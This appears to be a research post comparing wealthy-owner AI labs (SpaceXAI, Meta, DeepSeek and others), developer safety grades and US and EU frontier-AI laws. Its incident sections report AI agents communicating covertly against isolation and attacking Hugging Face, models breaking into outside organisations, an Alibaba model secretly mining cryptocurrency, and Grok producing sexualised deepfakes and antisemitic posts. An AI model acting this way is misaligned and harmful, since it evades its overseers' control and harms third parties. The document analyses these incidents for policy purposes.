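Google's lease costs $920 million a month according to SpaceX's regulatory filing, a better source than the New York Times, which reported about $800 million. According to a press story reposted by Low (2026), the lease covers 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029 and could bring in about $30 billion. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, more than five times the $1.90–2.20 that Epoch used for an H100, though the leased chips are probably newer and faster than H100s.

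Udinmwen (2026) writes in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that these rents make up more than half of SpaceX's income. However, the 52% share is for the whole AI segment, which also includes Grok, X and Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026. The rents are still the largest part of the segment. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes the business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that it helped SpaceX reach that profit.

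### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

In August 2026 Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". The New York Times, which reviewed the messages, reported that he also threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was struggling to compete. He told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. He also began demanding that they justify their use of computing power in weekly reports, according to the Turkish newspaper Takvim's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka mühendislerine ihanet uyarısı*.

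SpaceX appears to earn more by renting out chips than by running Grok on them. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each chip. If Grok earned $1 billion a year and ran only on the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, each chip would bring in less than $400 a month. The chips are different and the Grok figure is an outside estimate, so the true gap could be several times smaller, but renting would still bring in more. SpaceX has had trouble charging enough even for a popular product. Grok Bot, an AI agent that works through tasks on its own computer, had over 600,000 daily users by late October. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reported that on 1 November Musk called the cost of serving it "unsustainably high relative to revenue". If all of those users had paid for the most expensive subscription, at $200 a month, SpaceX would have earned $1.4 billion a year, compared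 with $11 billion a year from Google's lease alone.

On these figures, SpaceX gives up a great deal of rent whenever it trains its own models. This is a strong commercial reason to stop competing, but only for an owner who cares about the rent.

SpaceX is still adding computing capacity. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, and in November it announced plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas. It rents out part of its capacity, but a rough calculation suggests that nearly 800 megawatts remain for its own models. The first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 drew about 210 megawatts, so if Google's chips are similar, Google rents about an eighth of the total. If Anthropic pays the same price per megawatt, its $3.1 billion a month buys about 700 megawatts. The remainder is more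 than SpaceX's entire capacity a year earlier and enough to power three runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time. The real number could easily be a few hundred megawatts higher or lower, because the prices may differ, the start-up Reflection AI rents a share and new buildings keep opening.

### Where Grok stands now

xAI fell a long way behind the frontier and then caught up within a few versions of Grok. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the model 61 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). Grok 4.3, an earlier release, would have scored 38 on the same index. Grok 4.6 was also more than 60% cheaper per token than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

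It did not stay level for long. In the last week of November Grok 4.7 entered Arena's ranking for front-end programming, which means building the visible part of websites, in 29th place, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It scored 1,639, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 1,822. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a gap of D points gives the weaker model an expected share of the votes of

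P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 183 points means users would prefer Grok's work about 26% of the time. The ranking measures what voters like in one kind of coding, so it doesn't measure how Grok compares in biology or cyberattacks, which matter more for judging danger. But SpaceX's managers seem to agree that the company has slipped. Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI division, told employees in November that it was falling behind Anthropic. In the same month SpaceX disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, although the product continues.

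On 10 November Musk wrote that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, and that he expected Grok 5 to pass it in "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He gave no test results to support the forecast. If he is right, Grok 5 will overtake Opus 5.5 about four months after Anthropic released that model on 22 September. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 5.5 at the top of its range by releasing Fable 5.2 the day before Musk's post. Google and OpenAI followed with new flagships over the next nine days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases that month, and none is a Grok model.

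### Other companies that tried

xAI is one of many well-funded entrants, companies that try to reach the frontier mainly on the strength of an owner's or investors' money. The table compares it with eight others. Meta is a special case because it paid out of advertising profits, but Mark Zuckerberg controls it and it had to fight its way back to the frontier. The funding figures are the ones that the companies or the press announced at the dates given, and private companies may have raised more since.

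| Company | Money | Compute | Model | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Investors, lenders, then SpaceX | 1.7 gigawatts, part of it rented out | Grok 4.7 | 183 points on Arena's front-end list, November 2026 |
| Meta | Own profits; $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Planned over 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025 | Muse Wonder | 15 points on Arena's overall list, November 2026 |
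| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 163 points on the front-end list, November 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion (July 2025) | Rented | Inkling 2 Small | 180 points on the front-end list, November 2026 |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion (September 2025) | 3,000 H200s for Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Sixth among open-weight models on Arena at release |
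| Inflection | $1.3 billion (June 2023) | Planned 22,000 H100s | Inflection-2.5 (March 2024) | Close to GPT-4, a year later |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion (by April 2025) | Google's own AI chips | None by the end of 2025 | No model to compare |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion (October 2025) | Rents from SpaceX | No frontier model by the end of 2025 | No model to compare |
| Project Prometheus | $6.2 billion, partly from Jeff Bezos (November 2025) | Not disclosed | None by the end of 2025 | Aimed at engineering, not general-purpose AI |

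Arena's overall and front-end lists use separate scales, so score gaps on the two can't be compared directly. By the voting formula, Muse Wonder would win about 48% of comparisons with the overall leader, while DeepSeek's and Thinking Machines' models would win 28% and 26% against the front-end leader. Either company may have a better model that wasn't listed, and the Thinking Machines model on the list is a small one.

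Of the companies in the table, only Meta was level with the leaders in its most recent comparison. Inflection is the closest parallel to a lab funded by rich individuals, since its investors included Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, who also co-founded it. A year after GPT-4 came out, Inflection had a model that came close to it by the company's own tests. In the same month, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff.

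The failures are weak evidence that newcomers can't reach the frontier, though. Safe Superintelligence says it does not want to sell anything until it has built safe superintelligence, Project Prometheus has a narrower aim, and Reflection AI hadn't had its money for long. Only xAI and Meta have spent tens of billions of dollars.

### Talent, data, chips and time

Chips were the easiest thing for xAI to buy with its money. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment's research and development costs were $1.5 billion higher than a year earlier. Depreciation of GPUs accounted for 62% of the rise, cloud computing and data centres for 20%, and pay for only 18%. A company can buy chips that fast only if suppliers will sell to it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to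 China.

DeepSeek also shows how far a small group can get with fewer chips. According to its training report, the final run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. Epoch estimated that Grok 4 used about 88 times as many chip-hours. On the tests that DeepSeek published, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The whole programme cost more than the final run. A hedge fund that Liang ran paid for it, with no outside investors, so DeepSeek is a better example than xAI of a private owner paying for near-frontier AI.

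A well-funded entrant can still lose the few people who know how to spend its money, often to a richer rival. By February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders (the twelve include Musk) had left. Thinking Machines lost three of its co-founders to Meta and OpenAI within its first year. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, also went to Meta.

Meta's recovery suggests that enough money can fix this. Llama 4, its flagship in April 2025, disappointed. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI lab. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in senior roles were getting such offers. By November 2026 a Meta model ranked fourth overall. The recovery took about 17 months and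 one of the world's largest computing fleets, and Meta's very profitable business paid for it.

Data seems to have been less of an obstacle for xAI than for others. SpaceX calls X's live stream of posts a strategic advantage, and public text was available to everyone. But much of the improvement in recent models comes from training on tasks with checkable results, such as programming, and companies with many programmers as paying customers can see which answers work. SpaceX gained such customers by buying Cursor, but it is unknown how much the purchase contributed to Grok's rise in the summer of 2026.

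Of the things a developer needs, time is the hardest to reduce with money. xAI took two years from its founding to reach Grok 4, which looks fast partly because its staff had already trained such models elsewhere. More money can help a developer run more experiments at once, but some steps have to happen in sequence. For example, Grok 4.8 had finished its main training run by 10 November but still needed reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on a model's answers to improve it. Musk also said that engineers had rewritten much of the software for that stage in C and C++, with help from Starlink's engineers.

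### Renting chips or buying a lab

A rich newcomer can rent chips instead of building a data center as xAI did, but large blocks of modern chips are expensive. At Google's price of $920 million a month, the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised in 2025 would last just over two months, and Project Prometheus' $6.2 billion would last less than seven. A start-up can rent a much smaller block and try to use it more cleverly, as DeepSeek did. Providers can also turn customers away, but SpaceX rents to three developers that compete with Grok, so rivalry evidently doesn't stop such deals when the rent is high enough.

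Buying an existing lab would give an owner its weights, staff and chips at once. In February 2025, Musk led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but the board rejected the bid. A successful frontier lab has little reason to sell, and it usually costs more than one person can pay without partners. Struggling labs are easier to get. Microsoft took over most of Inflection's staff for a reported $650 million, about half of what investors had put into the company nine months before. A buyer content with last year's capabilities could look for a similar bargain.

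### Reaching the frontier and staying there

Money got xAI close to the best models about two years after it started, and again in August 2026. Both times the leaders moved ahead within weeks or months. One explanation is that staying at the frontier takes revenue as well as capital. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, was also a newcomer, and it has stayed at the frontier. It began with experienced researchers, raised billions from Amazon and Google, and then sold enough to help pay for the next models. In September 2026 SpaceX was renting chips to Anthropic because it had the capital but not the model sales.

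The leaders were close together by late November. In Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a blog post on OpenAI's latest models, the top systems tie at 62 on Artificial Analysis' index unless Fable 5.2 runs at its highest and most expensive setting. A company that misses one round of releases can drop several places in the ranking.

This difference matters a great deal to investors but less to anyone planning for misuse, because a malicious owner would need to reach a dangerous capability only once. Judging by xAI and DeepSeek, a private owner with several billion dollars has a fair chance of doing that if good researchers will join, and a lower chance if they won't.

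xAI's loss of position is also easier to reverse than Inflection's was. SpaceX kept the buildings and the chips, and under the May agreements it could end Anthropic's lease with 90 days' notice. In the meantime the rent helps to pay for more chips. At the New York Times' DealBook conference on 18 November, Musk said that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted far more capacity, perhaps another 10 gigawatts, though the two companies have announced no such contract. If they do sign one, SpaceX will be building the largest part of its computing capacity with a rival's money, and Musk will decide what to do with it when the leases end.

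## Do less cautious firms behave differently, and can outsiders tell?

Satellite images can show roughly how much computing power SpaceX has, but not how carefully the company would use it. Care matters because the case for worrying about wealthy owners turns partly on their intent. "Intent" covers several states of mind, and each leaves different evidence:

- Malice means wanting to cause harm.
- Carelessness means not wanting harm but taking too little trouble to prevent it.
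- Risky conviction means seeing the danger and going ahead anyway, because the prize seems worth it or because somebody worse might get there first.
- Commercial haste means knowing which precautions to take and skipping them because they cost time or customers.

A careless company should fix a problem soon after hearing about it. A company in a hurry will fix it if the fix is cheap and stall if the fix would drive away users. An owner acting on conviction will defend the decision. A malicious owner would try to leave no evidence, so public records are a poor place to look for one. The incidents described here point mostly to carelessness and haste, and none suggests that a developer set out to cause mass harm.

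### Grading the developers

The broadest outside comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average across the six areas on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

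| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
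| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

xAI was fourth in the December 2025 edition with a D. Its fall to seventh probably overstates how much its behaviour changed. The institute added an indicator for major safety incidents this time, which counted against xAI because of the images that Grok produced in January. xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey, although it had answered the previous one. Its score is 0.05 short of a D-.

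Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of letting people download and modify its models (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The objection is partly fair, because the index gives credit for safeguards and monitoring that work only while a company keeps control of its model. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety policy, and Mistral hasn't published one.

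The institute acknowledges a more serious limit. It relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and can't assess how well companies protect model weights. Careful but secretive companies will therefore score badly, while careless companies that write good documents will score better than they deserve.

The grades also allow a crude test of whether one dominant owner makes a firm less careful. Founders control four of the nine companies: xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Google, whose two founders hold just over half of the votes in its parent company. These four average 1.11, and the other five average 1.40. The gap is small compared with the spread within each group, from 0.47 to 2.01 among the founder-controlled companies and from 0.33 to 2.66 among the rest. Nine companies are too few to settle the question, but knowing who controls a developer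 would have been little help in guessing its grade.

### Documents and outside tests

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what its tests of a new model found. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. On 20 August, six weeks after launch, xAI published the card and the final version of its frontier safety policy, which it had promised for May.

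This looks like commercial haste, and xAI was not alone. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI did better with Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It published the model card on launch day and reported that the new model was more deceptive and more manipulative than the previous one, which a company that only wanted to look good would have left out.

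But according to the Future of Life Institute, the card contained no tests of whether the model could automate AI research and did not assign the model to any of the risk levels in xAI's own policy. It also mentioned no outside testers. By comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the British and American government testing bodies. Some had two to three weeks with versions that lacked the usual refusals. Google and Meta also hired several outside testers, and Anthropic used the British government body.

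Even the stronger arrangements have gaps. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after its staff were already using the model widely, and testers need the company's approval to publish their findings before release. None of the nine companies reported having an independent expert check its safety evaluations. The leaders therefore face more outside scrutiny than xAI, which faces almost none, but they set the terms of that scrutiny.

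The rewards companies offer for finding flaws show what they want outsiders to look for. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards whatever the question, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary software flaws, but its programme doesn't cover how its models behave.

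The institute's reviewers found some useful thresholds in xAI's safety policy, but called them "effectively non-binding" because the policy gives nobody the authority to act on them. xAI's owner could ignore them without breaking the policy. But the companies differ less in who can stop a launch than in their paperwork. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and Google has not said which body could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

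A published policy is also weak evidence of what a company will do later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Some of the new versions make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies with the best grades were the ones that weakened or dropped their promises, partly because they had made them, while xAI had promised less.

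### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok answers questions in public on X, so its failures are unusually easy to see. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

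On 8 July, the day before the launch of Grok 4, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts, and four days later it apologised. It said that an update to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate extremist posts by X users. One of the instructions it blamed was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

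The software error is consistent with carelessness, particularly because it lasted 16 hours, two months after xAI promised constant monitoring. But xAI chose the instruction itself because Musk wanted a chatbot less politically correct than its rivals, and the company accepted some risk of offensive output to get one.

The episode did xAI little commercial harm. On 14 July the US Department of Defense gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, in the same round as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Pentagon had as much reason as anyone to look into a supplier's record, so this is some evidence that buyers won't police developers' conduct.

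### The images of January 2026

The more serious case began on 31 December 2025. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* traces it to Musk sharing a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results on X.

Estimates of the scale differ because researchers counted different things over different periods:

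- The Decoder cites at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which is about 8,300 an hour.
- The Future of Life Institute cites a count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day.
- The institute also cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.
- The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 2% of the people appeared to be 18 or younger (Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*).

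AI Forensics used another AI model to judge ages, which is error-prone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure of 23,000 as a minimum count of images of child sexual abuse. The institute reported around 23,000 sexualised images depicting children, not all of which would necessarily meet a legal definition of abuse material. These caveats do not change the order of magnitude.

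The company first responded publicly on 4 January, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 8 January X restricted the feature to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned unlawful images into "a premium service" and showed that X could move quickly when it wanted to (The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*). On 15 January the company said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing. Guardian journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

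Governments reacted faster than usual. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The British media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks and removed illegal images quickly enough (Mann 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". In late January the European Commission opened its own case, partly to determine whether X had sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's new functions, as EU rules require when a change critically affects a large platform's risks (Nairametrics 2026, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*). In March three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into abuse images.

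Regulators have been slower to reach decisions. In October Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would determine whether X had complied with the law. It had also found that some accounts could still see pornography on X without proving their age, which X fixed. In the same month *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had stopped British users of the Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. That came more than nine months after the first complaints. The European case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote in December. She asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

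Carelessness explains only the first few days, because X then knew about the images and its first change still let paying customers continue making them. Clare McGlynn wrote in the New Statesman that Grok was "designed to have fewer 'guardrails' than its competitors", which suggests the harm came from a product decision. Musk's reply about censorship suggests he acted out of conviction, and charging for the feature suggests a commercial motive, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

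### Incidents at companies with better grades

Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at firms ranked highest in the index, so reputation was not a good guide to where they would occur.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models lasted from 11 to 13 July. An investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved channel, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later published a technical report and paused some of its training for two weeks.

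On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest of them in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The institute's experts, who gave Anthropic the highest grade in June, couldn't have known that such breaches had already happened.

A training run at Alibaba had gone wrong in a similar way. A model with 30 billion parameters opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Alibaba's firewall detected this before the company's researchers did, and they described it in a paper. The reviewers credited the company with handling it properly.

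Other highly graded companies have been accused of causing harm with their products. OpenAI employees reportedly recommended warning Canadian police about a user who later carried out a shooting. The company is said to have rejected the advice and only closed the account, and the user opened another. Sam Altman apologised and promised better procedures for contacting the police. Google faces a lawsuit over the suicide of a man who had become attached to its chatbot, and it replied that the chatbot had referred him to a crisis line many times. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about child safety on its platforms. Meta disputed the state's account of its chatbots.

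It would be a mistake to conclude that careful companies are the dangerous ones. The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = number of risky tests × chance of a breach per test × chance of disclosure

If one developer runs ten times as many security tests as another, has a third as many breaches per test and is twice as likely to disclose a breach, the public would see nearly seven times as many incidents (10 × 1/3 × 2) at the safer developer. OpenAI and Anthropic run many of these tests on very capable models, and both publicly disclosed their failures. xAI's model cards describe far less testing, so a shorter list of breaches would be little evidence that it is safer.

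Reputation seems to have predicted incidents caused by loose chatbot restrictions better than failures to contain capable agents in tests. xAI advertised a chatbot with fewer restrictions, and its worst incidents came from the lack of restrictions. The best-graded companies failed at containment, which depends on engineering that outsiders had no way to inspect. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, so it could easily change.

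### What Musk said and did

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had registered xAI in Nevada thirteen days earlier, and he announced it in July. By then he was saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

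Musk may have meant what he signed and expected others to ignore it, or he may have wanted a pause to give a newcomer time to catch up. The letter is consistent with both explanations, so it is nearly useless as evidence of what he would do. He had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so its failing grade for xAI is hard to attribute to a grudge or a favour.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence. This California bill on the safety of large models, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have bound xAI too. But the institute notes that the company has been largely silent on most other policy questions.

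Musk has since given a different reason for building AI. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, summarises a report by The Information on Musk's first meeting with Cursor's staff after SpaceX bought the company. Musk reportedly told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so his company had to build it first. Landymore finds this senseless because it shouldn't matter who builds something nobody can control. Musk's reasoning makes more sense if the builder can shape what the system values before losing control of it. The remark is a clear example of risky conviction, though the account is second-hand and from a private meeting. Karnofsky's worry about racing applies directly to an owner who thinks like this, because he would treat evidence that AI is dangerous as a reason to go faster.

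### What Bankman-Fried said and did

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's 2022 funding round with about $500 million. He was known for funding efforts to prevent pandemics and AI disasters, and for saying he wanted to earn as much money as possible so he could give it away.

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried questioned whether a second Earth would really double the value, but said he would play if it did. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

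The arithmetic shows what he was agreeing to. After n rounds, the expected number of Earths and the chance that anything is left are

expected Earths = (0.51 × 2)^n = 1.02^n

chance of survival = 0.51^n

After ten rounds the expected number of worlds is 1.22, so someone who cares only about the average should keep playing, even though the chance that anything survives is 0.12%. Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified in 2023 that he had described a similar bet in private. She said he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made the world more than twice as good.

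FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later for taking customers' money. His reassuring statements about doing good were a poor guide to his conduct. His one alarming statement was a better guide, though at the time it sounded like a philosophy puzzle. An admission that makes the speaker look worse usually deserves more weight than a promise that makes him look better, because people rarely have a reason to fake such an admission.

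Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic, about 8%, gave him no control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him nonvoting shares. FTX's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Amodei had the advantage over the public of having met Bankman-Fried, but he still didn't have to be sure of his intentions, only to make sure that the company would be safe if his doubts were justified. Withholding control isn't an option when the funder also owns the lab.

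### Signs an outsider could use

The value of a signal depends on how much more likely it is to come from a careful owner than a careless one, so good signals are hard for careless owners to imitate. Suppose 90% of careful owners and 70% of careless ones would sign a letter about AI risk. Someone who initially gave an owner a 50% chance of being careful should raise that only to 56% after seeing the signature. If 60% of careful owners but only 10% of careless ones would publish an embarrassing test result before a launch, seeing one published should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast explains why the Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

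The time between a warning and a working fix is one of the best signs of how cautious a firm is, because outsiders can measure it and the firm can't shorten it just by announcing a fix. X took eight days to limit Grok's images at all, fifteen to announce a block on its own site, and more than nine months to restrict the app in Britain. DeepSeek has a lower grade than xAI, and it never answered the researchers who found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. Yet somebody secured the database within about half an hour of their message. The quick fix doesn't make up for leaving the database open, but it suggests that DeepSeek treated the exposure as a mistake.

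Most companies promise improvements after an incident, and a second incident of the same type also helps outsiders judge whether they made them. Grok's posts of July 2025 came two months after xAI had promised closer monitoring, and the two incidents together reveal more about the company's habits than either would alone.

Outside testing is a useful sign of caution when testers see a model before launch and can publish without the developer's permission. Delaying a launch because of their findings is another. Employees see more than any tester, and employees reportedly wanted OpenAI to call the police. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, and some companies with decent written policies have poor records of applying them. Meta enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

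These signs can reveal carelessness and haste, but someone set on taking an enormous gamble might pass most of them by testing carefully first, and a malicious owner could pay for good paperwork. The signs also depend on the company having a public product. The institute chooses companies partly by their Arena ranking, so an owner who trained a model and kept it private would get no grade. With no model card or users, only staff and suppliers would be left to notice a problem.

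## Do law and outside oversight bind a wealthy owner?

A law can require owners to disclose information even if they don't want publicity. The main laws on frontier AI apply to anyone who passes a set amount of training compute or revenue, whatever they plan to do with the model.

### What triggers each law

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the developer's income.

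Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than that amount of compute. It reserves the heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", which must also have had gross revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote in early 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two tests, as does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work out of the first training run.

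Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid developers to silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier safety policy, summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, disclose how far outsiders took part in those tests, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

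| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 for registration, 2028 for safety policies and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must name major owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

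The Illinois column is based on the version the state senate passed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law has the same two thresholds and the same 2028 date for safety policies.

Developers have to report only a narrow set of incidents. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a catastrophic risk that comes true, or a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody and probably would not have qualified, nor would the sexualised images that Grok produced in January 2026.

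The Illinois audit goes furthest. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and assesses whether senior staff have real power to carry out the safety policy. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result.

### A founder with $1 billion and no revenue

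Suppose a founder spends $1 billion in one year on a new laboratory that sells nothing, and, for simplicity, that all of it goes on compute. At the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for chip utilisation and hourly price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million, so reaching the states' threshold of 10^26 costs about $250 million. Whether the laboratory reaches it depends on how much of its budget goes into one model, because the legal definitions don't mention experiments or abandoned models.

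| Share of budget in the final run | Cost of the run | Approximate FLOP | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (OpenAI's share in 2024) | $96 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | EU only |
| 22.6% (MiniMax's share) | $226 million | 8.9 × 10^25 | EU only |
| 50% | $500 million | 2.0 × 10^26 | EU and all three states |

Across the rest of Denain and Wu's ranges, crossing 10^26 could cost from $120 million to $560 million, so the second row could be above or below that threshold. A founder who spread the money as OpenAI did would probably have no obligations under any of the three state laws. The EU's rules would apply only if the laboratory offered its model in Europe.

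If the founder does put half the money into one run, the laboratory becomes a frontier developer with only the lighter duties. Even those have little force, because the fines apply only to large developers. For example, the California Legislature's *CA SB53* forbids every frontier developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk but fines only the large ones for doing so. The protection for safety staff is stronger, since an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and the court can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees.

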